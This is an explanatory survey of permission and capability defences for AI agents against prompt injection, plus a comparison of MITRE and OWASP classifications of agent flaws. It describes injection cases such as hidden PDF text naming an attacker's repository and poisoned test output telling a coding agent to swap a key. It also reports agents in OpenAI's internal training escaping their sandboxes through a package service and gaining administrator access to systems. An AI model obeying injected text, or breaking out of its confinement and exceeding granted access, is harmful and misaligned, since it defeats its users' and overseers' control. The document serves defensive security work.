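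A CaMeL policy examines one tool call at a time, which makes some rules hard to express. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team whose agent may disconnect a computer from the network only after getting approval. CaMeL would discover a missing approval only when the program tried to disconnect the computer, possibly after a long investigation. Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks the program before it runs. It converts the program into a diagram of all the paths it could take, then tests rules such as this one on every path:

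Always (disconnected ⇒ approved)

If a path breaks the rule, CaMeLoT shows the privileged model where, so the model can rewrite the program. No tool has run yet, so the feedback cannot contain an attacker's text or reveal a secret that a tool returned. CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about what must eventually happen, such as closing every incident ticket. It simplifies loops to check them, so it may reject some safe programs.

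CaMeLoT can also extract some rules from the user's request, which addresses a weakness of standing policies. A standing policy for sending email has to cover every request Maya might make, but whether a particular document should go to Bob depends on her current request.

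## Systems that grant an agent authority one task at a time

Least privilege requires knowing what a program is for. The developer of a torch app knows that it needs the phone's light but not the owner's contacts. An agent, however, gets its task only when the user types a request, and it may change its plan after reading an email or a web page, so a permission that is essential for one request may be dangerous for the next.

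*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* contrasts agents with Android apps. Android's developers define the permissions, an app's developer selects the ones the app needs, and the user sees that selection when installing the app. This works because most apps do a fixed set of jobs. With agents, "there is no app developer and there is no app", so the system has to work out the permissions from the user's words and adjust them as the task develops.

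A language model could translate the user's request into a formal policy, but nobody could prove that it would always translate correctly. Ideally, the policy would permit exactly the actions that the request permits. Software can't check this directly because ordinary language is ambiguous. For example, a program can't enforce "do not share sensitive data" until someone defines "sensitive". The position paper treats this translation as an open research problem.

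### MiniScope and Progent

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) adapts the phone permission model to agents. It uses OAuth scopes, the named permissions that services such as Gmail and Slack already offer when a user connects an outside app. The agent's model submits a plan, and an ordinary program calculates the smallest set of scopes that covers it. The user can allow those scopes once, for the session or permanently.

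MiniScope calculates the least privilege a plan needs, which is more reliable than asking a model to choose. Proprietary models reached only 70–83% optimality, and open-source models 20–34%. But an injected instruction may already have changed the plan, in which case the user has to notice that the permission request looks wrong. A scope also covers every call within it, so an agent with permission to send email can send it to anyone. Zhu and colleagues exclude attacks within a granted scope from MiniScope's guarantee.

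There may be no single "least" set. Two scopes might each allow the necessary call plus a different unnecessary one, so neither would be narrower than the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope's designers do not discuss whether their solution is unique.

Progent, which Shi, He and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Progent*, restricts arguments as well as tools. A model writes rules based on the user's request, such as one that allows Slack messages only to Alice. It then proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions, tests whether the new rules allow anything the old ones did not:

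allowed(new) ⊆ allowed(old)

If this holds, the change is a narrowing and takes effect automatically. Any other change needs approval. On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and only 6% of the proposed changes needed approval.

The 1.0% figure comes from an experiment that automatically approved every expansion to simulate a careless user. Approving everything disables the solver's guarantee, so the result mainly shows that these attacks seldom misled GPT-4o, which wrote the rules, and provides little evidence about the guarantee itself.

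### IntentCap's single-use grants

*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes IntentCap, which grants permission for one operation at a time and restricts where each part of the grant may come from. Each grant, called a lease, specifies the operation, its target and arguments, how many times it may be used, when it expires and how far one agent may pass it to others.

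Four sources contribute to a lease:

- *The user's request* supplies the goal, the selected files, the permitted destinations and any approvals.
- *Workflow instructions*, such as a reusable guide to extracting tables, supply the procedure.
- *Tool descriptions* supply the available functions and the arguments they accept.
- *The running environment*, which includes documents and tool results, supplies observed values.

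IntentCap's design assigns each field of the lease to one source, and no other source may fill it. A document can supply a figure for a spreadsheet but cannot choose where the spreadsheet is sent. CaMeL also tracks the source of each value, but its developers must write policies that use this information.

A labeller assigns text to a source by its position. Text the user types belongs to the request, and text a tool returns belongs to the environment. Text of unclear origin, such as a document the user has pasted in, cannot fill any field that grants authority. Another component reads the user's maximum authority from structured parts of the message, such as selected files and named destinations.

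A language model then proposes a lease, and a fixed checker accepts or rejects it. The checker requires:

authority(lease) ⊆ authority(user's request)

The model can choose between two permitted destinations or ask for fewer uses, but it can't add a destination or enlarge an approval. Zheng and colleagues assume that an attacker may completely control the model, so the guarantee depends on the labeller, the checker, the software that enforces the checker's decisions, and the component that reads the user's authority.

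### A lease for one GitHub issue

In Zheng and colleagues' example, a user selects two PDFs and asks an agent to extract their tables, save them as spreadsheets and create one GitHub issue in the repository `org/proj`. For the last step, the model proposes a lease with these contents:

| Field | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Create an issue | Tool description |
| Repository | `org/proj` | User's request |
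| Text of the issue | A summary of the tables | The PDFs |
| Number of uses | One | User's request |

1. *Issue*: the model points to the place in the user's message that names `org/proj`. The checker confirms that the name is there and that the lease stays within the user's request.
2. *Use*: the agent creates the issue. The checker marks the lease as used in the same step that authorises the action, so a second request cannot slip in between.
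3. *Refusal*: hidden text in a PDF names an attacker's repository, and the model proposes a lease for that one. It cannot point to the name in the user's message, so the checker refuses.

The agent could not create a second issue in `org/proj` either, because the lease has expired. The same rule also guards against the model accidentally mistaking a table heading for the repository's name. But a PDF may legitimately contribute to the issue's text, so an attacker could still use it to put a false figure in the issue.

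### What the replay tests establish

Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from AgentDojo and three other benchmarks, and IntentCap's checker accepted no unsafe action. In a separate test of usefulness, IntentCap covered all 3,813 harmless reference actions and passed 2,554 of 2,556 applicable checks against the correct answers.

The paper also tests whether the four sources need to be separate. When all four were merged into one trusted source, the checker wrongly accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have refused, or 94%. Merging just two sources produced error rates of 43% to 50%, depending on the pair. In seven specially written multi-step tasks, a policy without field ownership accepted all seven violations.

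Another 38 checks covered other points where an agent can exceed its authority, including running commands and handing work to another agent. IntentCap allowed the 17 authorised actions and blocked the 21 violations. It also matched the intended scope of 24 leases the researchers had labelled by hand, while every alternative granted too much authority in some cases.

These tests use recorded actions, so they show that the checker applies its rules correctly when the labels are right. Zheng and colleagues leave the time enforcement takes, live attacks and attacks on the labelling to future work. The merged-source result suggests how much would go wrong if the labeller failed.

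IntentCap avoids part of the translation problem by taking authority from structured selections. But if a user asks for an issue "in the usual place", there is no named repository to copy into the lease, and someone would have to ask which one the user meant.

### AgentCap's signed tokens

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a policy engine that examines each tool call the model requests and, if the call passes, issues a short-lived, digitally signed token. A separate gateway verifies the token before forwarding the call to the tool. People write AgentCap's rules before the agent starts work.

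In the published banking policy, a payment token lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment. The agent must already hold a token for checking the balance, and trusted text must support the choice of recipient. An account number in a retrieved document is not enough unless the user has also named the recipient. The policy can also forbid an agent from holding certain permissions together, such as access to customer records and permission to contact outsiders.

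The model must also select a purpose from a permitted list, but this is a weak safeguard because an attacker who controls the model can make it select a false one, such as paying a bill. The rule about recipients does not depend on whether the selected purpose is true.

AgentCap gives each agent a trust score between 0 and 1, which falls by 30% after each refused request. After a normal outcome, the score recovers 1% of its distance from 1. The default starting score is 0.8, and the banking policy requires at least 0.8 for a payment. One refusal lowers the score to 0.56, after which the agent needs 79 normal outcomes to regain permission to pay:

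1 − 0.44 × 0.99⁷⁹ ≈ 0.801

An attacker who can't redirect a payment might still block legitimate ones by provoking a single refusal. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tried 23 combinations of settings without blocking a legitimate request, but each trial included only one such request.

Their main tests used AgentDojo's 949 attacks and 1,054 from InjecAgent, another collection of prompt injections:

| Test and model | Successful attacks without AgentCap | With AgentCap | Tasks completed under attack without AgentCap | With AgentCap |
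|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 73.6% | 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 75.7% | 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 74.1% | 69.9% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 73.0% | 69.9% |

Each figure comes from a single run, and GPT-5.4 ran with its reasoning turned off. Some of the remaining attacks only changed the agent's written answer, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. Others used an argument that the policy did not protect or a field that the policy's writers had forgotten to label as untrusted.

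Under attack, AgentCap also completed more AgentDojo tasks than Progent (74.9% against 59.6%), and attacks succeeded at a similar rate against both. But the comparison favours AgentCap, because Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote its policies after reading descriptions of the benchmark's tasks, whereas Progent had to generate a policy for each request as it arrived. Least privilege is hard for agents because nobody knows the tasks in advance, and the test removed that problem. A bank with a short list of services could write such policies, but the developer of a general office assistant would struggle to.

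### Authority passed between agents

*DelegateGuard* addresses agents that hand work to other agents. Suppose one agent summarises a confidential contract and asks a second to format the summary. The first agent may read and rewrite the text and send it to the user or to internal systems. It gives the formatter permission only to rewrite the text and send it to the user. If the contract contains a hidden instruction for the formatter to send the text to an outside server, a program outside the model blocks the transfer.

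Every grant lists its holder, its purpose, the kinds of data it covers, the permitted operations and destinations, and how many more times agents may pass authority on. A new grant must stay within the old one in every respect. For destinations and the remaining number of handovers, the rules are:

destinations(new) ⊆ destinations(old)  and  handovers(new) < handovers(old)

Cancelling a grant cancels every grant that came from it. This matters when a worker is still waiting in a queue after the user has called off the task. AgentCap also lets agents delegate tokens, but the new token must cover the same action and resource, with no more time or uses than the original. DelegateGuard can remove individual operations and destinations as well.

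The first experiment tested DelegateGuard against 45 attacks, one for each combination of five office workflows, three routes for the injected text and three kinds of violation. DelegateGuard stopped them all and allowed all 45 matching harmless actions. The paper rightly calls this a conformance check, because each attack required something the grant excluded by definition.

In a second experiment, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, could exchange messages with other agents and try again after a refusal. Without protection, secrets leaked in 38 of 45 attacked workflows. With DelegateGuard, they leaked in nine, all of them code reviews, and the agents completed every harmless task. Each code review legitimately ended in a comment that outsiders could read. DelegateGuard checks whether an agent may post the comment, but not what it contains.

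A list of permitted destinations did as well as DelegateGuard in some of the leakage tests. But DelegateGuard blocked all ten actions in which an agent acted after cancellation or sent the wrong data to a permitted destination, while the list allowed them all.

These results depend on the first grant, which a trusted "adapter" creates from the user's task, using templates in the prototype. Adding one outside destination for convenience let 30 of the 45 attacks succeed, although the enforcement code was unchanged. Only the attacks that relied on cancelled grants still failed.

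CapScope applies the same idea to coding agents. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) gives the example of a poisoned test that prints a message telling the agent to replace a security key in the source code. One agent runs the tests and another edits the code, so the agent that reads the message doesn't have permission to make the change, even though editing is part of the overall task.

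In 75 runs with CapScope, the injected action took effect three times, compared with 33 to 47 times under the three alternatives. CapScope completed 68 repairs, and the alternatives completed 68 to 72. But CapScope does not make a permitted command safe. A command that runs the project's tests also runs the project's code, so the agent still needs a sandbox.

### If the attacker's text helps write the policy

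A model that reads an attacker's text may write a policy that suits the attacker. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises this objection to Progent, whose rules might loosen after a tool returns an injected instruction. Designers have responded in several ways, but each leaves part of the problem unsolved.

Some systems finish writing the policy before the agent reads anything untrusted. CapScope's model receives only the user's request and the names of the project's files, and the program then freezes the permissions. Progent also derives its initial rules from the request alone. With updates turned off, these rules still reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. PAuth, proposed in *Beyond OAuth* (2026), goes further by treating the request itself as authorisation for each operation and its arguments, and no permission remains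 after the task ends.

A request may not contain enough information to determine the agent's permissions. In Progent's main example, a user asks an agent to do whatever Alice's email lists. The request justifies finding the email, but the later permissions depend on what Alice wrote. Even a complete request can be ambiguous, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a manipulated prompt may lead PAuth to authorise more than the user intended. File names can also contain injected text, a case Bouras and colleagues did not test.

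Another defence is to let the model propose policy changes but have a fixed checker accept only those that narrow the policy. This prevents an attacker from adding permissions, but not from influencing which ones remain. Suppose Progent's current rules allow Slack messages to anyone, and the agent is about to look up the right recipient. A false directory entry could lead the model to propose allowing messages only to the attacker, and the checker would accept the change because it narrows the policy. IntentCap avoids this attack by taking destinations only from the user's request, but then it can't use a directory to find a destination the user hasn't authorised.

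Fixed checks also depend on trustworthy inputs. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) describes a defence that hides an email-sending tool until the system has recorded that the recipient is confirmed. The defence worked when only trusted software could create that record, but failed when injected text could create it too.

The remaining reply is to ask the user before expanding the agent's authority. Human review reduced successful attacks on Progent to zero in AgentDojo, but people examining policies for an experiment may be more careful than someone trying to finish their work. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one company's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. That figure is consistent with approval fatigue, though it doesn't show how many of the requests were harmful. In MiniScope's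 simulation of three months of Gmail use, the confirmation rate ranged from 18% to 60%, depending on the type of user, and many people would find 60% tiresome.

For consequential actions, the best approach is probably to set an initial policy from trusted input, narrow it automatically, and ask the user a few specific questions. "May the agent create an issue in this repository?" is easier to judge than a request for full access to GitHub. The system should also show where it got the repository's name, so that the user can see whether it came from a stranger's document.

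### Testing permissions the agent never used

An ordinary attack test can miss an overly broad policy, because if the model ignores the injected instruction, the test doesn't show whether the policy would have blocked the resulting call. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks whether a defence would allow or block calls that the agent never attempted.

In one AgentDojo task, a landlord's notice announces a rent increase, and the agent has to change a standing payment. The injected instruction asks for the same tool but a different payment, with the attacker as recipient. A policy that merely allows the tool would permit both changes. Ajar calculates leakage as the share of unnecessary calls that the defence permits, weighted by harm:

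leakage = weight of unnecessary calls allowed ÷ weight of all unnecessary calls

A needless balance check has a weight of 1, and a payment to a stranger has a weight of 27. A defence that blocks the first but allows the second therefore has a leakage of 27/28, or about 96%. Ajar also records how many necessary calls the defence allows, since a defence that blocked every call would have no leakage.

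Sharma and colleagues tested five defences, including Progent and CaMeL. Two had almost the same leakage but differed by 37 percentage points in the share of tasks they completed. The results also varied with the model that made the decisions and across repeats of the same questions. A company that uses a model to write policies should therefore repeat such tests after changing the model, even if the enforcement code stays the same.

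### Which of these systems use capabilities?

Several of these papers use the word "capability", but not always in Hardy's sense of a reference that carries permission. Iyer and Suresh Babu's "capability minimization" means limiting tool exposure. Bouras and colleagues use "capabilities" for the permissions in CapScope but state that it is not an object-capability system, because the model still identifies files by name and a separate table determines what it may do with them.

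| System | Form of permission | Relation to Hardy's capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| MiniScope | OAuth scopes | Ordinary permissions |
| Progent | Rules about tools and arguments | Ordinary permissions |
| CapScope | A table of permissions for each agent | Ordinary permissions, with capability-style delegation |
| IntentCap | A single-use lease | A narrow permission, checked against the source of each field |
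| AgentCap | A signed token for an action and a resource | Unforgeable, but issued for calls the model describes in text |
| DelegateGuard | An unforgeable identifier linked to a grant | Close to Hardy's idea in delegation and revocation |

AgentCap's tokens look most like capabilities, but their signatures would not stop a misdirected payment. The model writes the recipient's account number as ordinary text, and the software requests a token for that call. If an attacker has changed the number, the software requests a token for a payment to the attacker's account. The protection comes from checking where the number came from. Under Hardy's proposed remedy, by contrast, the customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, so the same act would choose the file and prove permission to use it.

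IntentCap's rule about destinations has a similar effect without combining the two in a single object. A PDF can name any repository on GitHub, but the name grants no authority because the PDF's contents are not allowed to determine which repository is used.

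## How MITRE, OWASP and security researchers classify these failures

The flaw in DeepSeek's chat page has at least three names. In the catalogue of software mistakes kept by MITRE, a US non-profit, it is cross-site scripting. OWASP calls it improper output handling, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats it as a failure of complete mediation and secure information flow. Developers find different advice under each name, which can affect the remedy they use.

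### MITRE's preference for older entries

MITRE's CVE catalogue lists individual vulnerabilities, while its Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists the kinds of mistake behind them. Analysts who record a new vulnerability usually link it to a CWE entry.

In July 2024 MITRE added CWE-1426, "Improper Validation of Generative AI Output". It applies when a product uses a generative model but doesn't properly check that the output follows the product's security, content or privacy policy. This is close to OWASP's output-handling category, which the entry cites. Yet MITRE discourages analysts from linking real vulnerabilities to CWE-1426, because the entry may change substantially and people may use it for problems that have nothing to do with validation. Analysts should first check whether a better-known mistake was the root cause. MITRE suggests three:

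| Mistake | Older entry | A case that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Someone adds instructions to a model's input or output | CWE-77, command injection | The CV that told a recruiter's model to approve it |
| Software runs a model's output as code | CWE-94, code injection | LangChain's calculator |
| Software fails to encode a model's output | CWE-116, improper encoding or escaping | DeepSeek's chat page |

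The cases in the last column are not MITRE's own. CWE-1426 gives one real example, a graphical interface for ChatGPT that checked what users typed but not what the model returned. MITRE describes it as a chain in which the missing output check led to cross-site scripting, so the older cross-site scripting entry is still needed to explain the failure in the browser.

MITRE likewise classifies prompt injection as a type of command injection. When it introduced CWE-1426, it added a prompt-injection example to its command-injection entry, and prompt injection now has its own entry, reproduced in CIRCL's *CWE-1427*. According to that entry, a model often cannot distinguish malicious instructions from legitimate ones. The remedies for older kinds of command injection may therefore not work for prompt injection, as the UK's NCSC warned about comparisons with SQL injection.

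### Excessive agency under an older name

MITRE attached OWASP's term "excessive agency" to an existing entry, CWE-250, "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges". The entry covers products that perform an operation with more privilege than the operation needs. One of its examples is a file-transfer program with a memory bug. The bug wouldn't help an attacker in most such programs, but this one ran with special privileges it didn't need. The harm from prompt injection likewise depends largely on what the agent has permission to do.

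Version 4.20 of the catalogue, published in April 2026, gives "Excessive Agency" as an alternate term for this weakness. MITRE's *CWE-250* adds that agent designers may use components with more privileges than the user intends. Its advice, which draws heavily on a 2005 article about least privilege, is that programs should raise their privileges as late as possible and drop them as soon as possible. IntentCap's single-use leases do roughly the same for agents. Analysts may freely use this entry for real vulnerabilities, unlike CWE-1426.

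But MITRE's note on excessive agency mentions only excessive functionality and excessive permissions, not excessive autonomy, OWASP's third root cause. The omission fits the definition of CWE-250, which covers unnecessary privileges. The car-rental assistant that cancelled forty bookings by mistake had no unnecessary privilege, because it had exactly the permission its job required.

MITRE also warns that the term "might apply to multiple weaknesses". One candidate is CWE-862, "Missing Authorization", which fits the payout account case well because the toolkit changed the merchant's bank account without checking whether anyone had approved the new one.

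### The AI view

CWE-862 is one of 17 weaknesses, out of 944 in the catalogue, that MITRE selected for a new "view" in version 4.20. A view is a selection of entries for a particular audience, in this case people who build, buy or study AI products. MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* divides them into two overlapping categories:

| Category | Weaknesses |
|---|---|
| Specific to AI | Failure to handle images or sounds altered to fool a recognition system |
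| Both categories | Unvalidated model output, prompt injection, and model settings that cause too many errors |
| General software | Thirteen others, including cross-site scripting, code injection, missing encoding, unnecessary privileges and server-side request forgery |

The overlap is odd because MITRE describes the general category as weaknesses that often appear in products without AI, but prompt injection requires a language model. MITRE's view also omits SQL injection, although Spain's cybersecurity institute classified Langroid's 2026 flaw as SQL injection.

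Thirteen of the 17 entries are purely conventional, which supports the claim that most of these flaws are old, but the count doesn't measure how often each one occurs. None of the 17 describes the forty cancelled bookings. The entry on model settings comes closest, but a well-configured model can still misread a date.

In its notes on the view, MITRE questions how much the distinction between "control" and "data" matters, though the AI community treats confusion of the two as a deep problem. MITRE classifies weaknesses by insecure behaviour, whether the cause is a design, a line of code, a configuration or a model's response to data. By MITRE's reasoning, if a mail program forwards a private message to a stranger, the behaviour is equally insecure whether a programmer made a mistake or a model followed a hidden instruction.

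That is a sensible way to organise a catalogue, but it is less helpful to someone repairing the program. Although a programmer can find and correct a faulty line of code, nobody can edit a model so that it will certainly ignore the next hidden instruction. The repair has to go somewhere else, such as the mail tool's permissions.

MITRE expects to update the AI view frequently. It has since released version 5.0 of the catalogue, which added 16 weaknesses and deprecated three.

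### How OWASP ranked the risks in 2026

OWASP's list tells developers which risks to deal with first. Until 2026, the order depended on practitioners' judgement. For the August 2026 edition, the project also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. Of these, 6,639 (86%) had enough detail for the project's classifiers to sort, according to ReversingLabs, a software security company.

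The practitioners' vote still counts for three-quarters of the result:

score = 0.75 × vote + 0.25 × incidents

If both parts run from 0 to 100, a risk that scores 90 with practitioners and 20 on the incident record would score 72.5 overall, while one that scores 40 and 90 would score 52.5. The project's leaders chose these weights because they intended the list to express a consensus and didn't want one unusual year of incidents to overturn it.

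Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third. Unbounded consumption, which covers the uncontrolled use of computing resources, rose further, from tenth to sixth, although Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) calls excessive agency's climb the biggest on the list. Michael Bargury, who traced the attack on Cline, says in a statement published by OWASP (2026) that the vote and the incidents agree more clearly on excessive agency than on any other risk.

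Larry Maccherone, the founder of Lumenize, does not accept the ranking. He told ReversingLabs that "the cure for excessive agency is more agency", because an AI system needs freedom to find and repair its own faults. That argument works better for code than for live data. An agent can repair code in a test copy without permission to delete a production database. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, before any feedback could have helped.

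Improper output handling fell from fifth place to tenth, the largest fall on the list, even though OWASP widened the category. It now explicitly includes terminals that act on control characters and programs that automatically fetch images or other resources named in a model's output. The category therefore covers leaks like EchoLeak as well as script injection. Encoding the output stops an injected script but would not have stopped EchoLeak's image from loading, so developers can't choose a remedy from the category alone.

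### Why rank does not measure novelty

A high rank means that practitioners worry about a risk, that it appears often in the records, or both. Both can be true of an old flaw. Excessive agency may have risen in the ranking because companies gave agents more tools and permissions, which would make excess privilege more common without making it a new kind of mistake.

A low rank doesn't show that a risk has become less serious. Advait Patel, a security engineer quoted by ReversingLabs, says output handling fell "because everything above it got more urgent". The number of flaws could even have grown while the category fell, since the list has only ten places.

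The incident figures also depend on how people record incidents. Ranked by incidents alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten, but the vote kept it first. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP attributes the low count to security teams working hard to stop prompt injection, so that fewer successful attacks reach the public databases. This may be true, but it is hard to test, because OWASP could treat a high count as evidence of danger and still explain a low one by good defences.

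Another possible explanation is that analysts follow MITRE's advice and record the underlying weakness rather than the attack, so many prompt injections appear in the databases under other names. The prompt injection against Discourse, for example, is recorded as cross-site scripting. OWASP's classifiers may have recognised some of these cases from their descriptions, but short entries often omit how the harmful text reached the model.

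Misinformation showed the opposite pattern, ranking low in the vote and high in the incident records. It rose only from ninth to seventh because the records had a quarter of the weight. Invicti says misinformation matters because agents now act on false answers that a person might once have read and ignored. By that reasoning, the car-rental assistant's wrong date is misinformation, and its cancellation of the bookings is excessive agency. Recording the incident under only one category undercounts the other.

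### Eleven attacks and five principles

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* sorts attacks by the security principles they violate: least privilege, complete mediation, secure information flow, tamper resistance and the "human weak link." Tamper resistance means that an attacker cannot alter the parts of a system that enforce its security. The "human weak link" principle requires designers to account for mistakes by users, administrators and developers.

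The paper applies these principles to eleven attacks. It marks secure information flow as violated in all of them, so the last column below lists only the other violated principles.

| Attack | What happened | Other principles marked |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | An email made Copilot put private data in a link | Least privilege, complete mediation |
| Devin, exposed files | A web page made a coding agent publish its files online | Least privilege |
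| ChatGPT memories | Outside text entered ChatGPT's long-term memory and caused later conversations to leak | Tamper resistance |
| Amp | A coding agent changed its own security settings | Tamper resistance |
| DeepSeek | A document produced a script that could take over an account | Complete mediation |
| Terminal | A model's output contained control characters | Complete mediation |
| ChatGPT Operator | A browsing agent copied personal details to an attacker's page | Human weak link |
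| Devin, leaked secrets | A coding agent sent stored credentials to an outside server | Least privilege |
| Cursor | A task ticket made a coding agent leak credentials | Least privilege |
| Claude Code | A coding agent leaked keys through a command that needed no approval | Least privilege |
| AI ClickFix | A web page tricked an agent into running a command | Least privilege, human weak link |

The written descriptions of the attacks don't always match these marks:

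| Principle | Attacks marked in the paper's table | Attacks in the written descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | 11 | 11 |
| Least privilege | 6 | 7 |
| Complete mediation | 3 | 4 |
| Tamper resistance | 2 | 3 |
| Human weak link | 2 | 1 |

The descriptions add least privilege to the attack on ChatGPT's memories, and complete mediation and tamper resistance to the attack on Cursor. They don't list the human weak link as a violation in the Operator case, although they warn that users may lack the patience to confirm every step. These differences are small, and information flow and least privilege rank first either way.

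The score of eleven out of eleven is less informative than it looks, because the paper uses "information flow" in two senses. In DeepSeek's case, a secret token could leave the user's browser, while the stated violation for Devin's exposed files is that the agent accepted instructions from an unknown source. Every indirect prompt injection starts with untrusted text reaching a model, so a principle this broad fits all of them. It also doesn't identify the fix that would have been enough for DeepSeek, which was to encode the reply.

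The researchers also chose the cases themselves. Ten of the eleven cite work by Johann Rehberger, who co-wrote the paper, so the sample largely reflects what one person looked for. The paper's main argument excludes failures without an outside attacker, such as Replit's accident. The table shows that old principles can describe varied attacks on agents, but not what proportion of all agent failures they would cover.

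### A breakout without an outside attacker

The paper discusses one failure that no outsider directed. OpenAI was training and evaluating agents internally, with some safeguards turned off and each run in its own sandbox. The agents could reach a shared service for downloading software packages, and they used it to communicate between sandboxes and get around the limits on their network access. They then compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

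Each of the weaknesses has a precedent. The package service made outside requests on the agents' behalf, as the Teams service did in EchoLeak. Its shared storage let one run affect another, as Cline's cache did with workflows. The agents needed only to download packages but could make arbitrary requests. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes these as failures of complete mediation, information flow and least privilege. It argues that the failures show designers must apply these principles across the whole boundary, including shared services and indirect routes, not that containment is useless.

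The incident also supports the objection, which the paper tries to answer, that capable agents will find holes in whatever confines them. Human researchers had to search Copilot's list of permitted domains for a service that would forward a request, but here the agents found the route themselves while trying to complete their tasks. The principles are the same, but a mistake in applying them becomes more dangerous if the confined program can look for it.

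### Old principles that are hard to apply

In an earlier work, *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, the same researchers (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) are more explicit about what is new. They conclude that traditional principles can stop many attacks on agents but that some kinds of attack expose "genuinely new problems". The two works have the same fourteen authors and use the same eleven attacks, so they count as one opinion. The researchers identify four difficulties.

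First, security often depends on a probabilistic component. Processors can mark an area of memory as data so that the computer never runs it as code. Christodorescu and colleagues ask readers to imagine building a defence on a mark that worked only some of the time. If a model correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests, an attacker will look for the other 1%.

This difficulty disappears if designers don't rely on the model for security. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) compares a model to a computer user who might fall for a phishing email. It argues that an agent's protections should hold even when an attacker controls the model, just as an operating system should stay secure whatever its users do. CaMeL's interpreter and ScopeGate follow the same principle.

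Another difficulty is that an agent's permissions have to change with its task. In one example, a user asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects. In GitLab, the agent should only be able to open that issue and write in its comment box. The user then asks for a summary of the issue, so the agent should lose its permission to write. The program could clear the agent's memory, which is safe but discards useful information. Otherwise it has to set new permissions while the prompt still contains text from strangers.

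Agents that operate a screen also make it hard to decide where to check their actions. A rule about mouse clicks is almost useless, because a click at the same position may save a file on one page and delete it on another. ceLLMate, a sandbox for browser agents described by Christodorescu and colleagues, instead checks the web requests that clicks produce, because a request to delete a file is much easier to recognise than a click that does so. This is an ordinary case of complete mediation once a suitable place for the check has been found.

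The last difficulty is that agents sometimes need to follow instructions they find while working on a task. For example, an agent that reads a tool's documentation should adjust its behaviour accordingly. Christodorescu and colleagues compare this to programs that load plugins or scripts while running, a long-standing security problem. Browsers manage it by identifying which site a script came from and limiting what the script can do. A model has no reliable equivalent of either protection once the text is in its prompt.

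All four difficulties resemble older ones, so "new" may be too strong a word for the weaknesses, though it better describes the work of repairing them. MITRE can correctly classify the payout account as missing authorisation even though, as Christodorescu and colleagues correctly point out, nobody knows how to derive the right authorisation rule from every possible request.

### Should the newer names survive?

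The best reason to keep OWASP's names is that they reach the people who need them. OWASP wrote the 2023 list for developers who were adding language models to products quickly and had to gather security advice from scattered sources. A developer building a chatbot may never open the entry "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", but will probably look at a list of risks for language-model applications.

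Old names can also encourage false confidence. Steve Wilson, who founded the OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that prompt injection first seemed comparable to SQL injection, which careful developers could largely avoid, but that assumption proved wrong. CWE-250, the older name for excessive agency, also doesn't cover an agent that uses a justified permission at the wrong moment.

However, a new name can lead developers to miss a remedy that already works. CWE-1426, for example, recommends running the model's output without privileges, comparing outputs by meaning, monitoring them with external guardrails, and training the model on good and bad examples. Output encoding appears only further down, in the advice about which other entry to use, so a developer who stopped at the recommended measures might buy a monitoring product for a flaw that one call to an encoding function would fix.

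OWASP's numbers are unsuitable for permanent records because they change with each ranking. LLM06 meant excessive agency in 2025 and means unbounded consumption in 2026, while output handling has been LLM02, LLM05 and LLM10. CWE-250, by contrast, still has the number it had in a 2009 list of the most dangerous programming errors. OWASP's 2026 edition partly solves this problem with an appendix that links all ten risks to CWE and eight other frameworks and gives the version of each framework.

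There is little reason to give insecure output handling a separate name when the output goes to a browser, a terminal or a fixed database query, because the older names lead directly to remedies that still work. The case for a separate name is stronger for excessive agency, because no single older entry covers all three of its root causes. A team can use OWASP's term when reviewing a design and the CWE entries when recording a particular flaw. For Langroid's flaw, the team would record both SQL injection and CWE-250, because the worst attack also needed an over-privileged database role.
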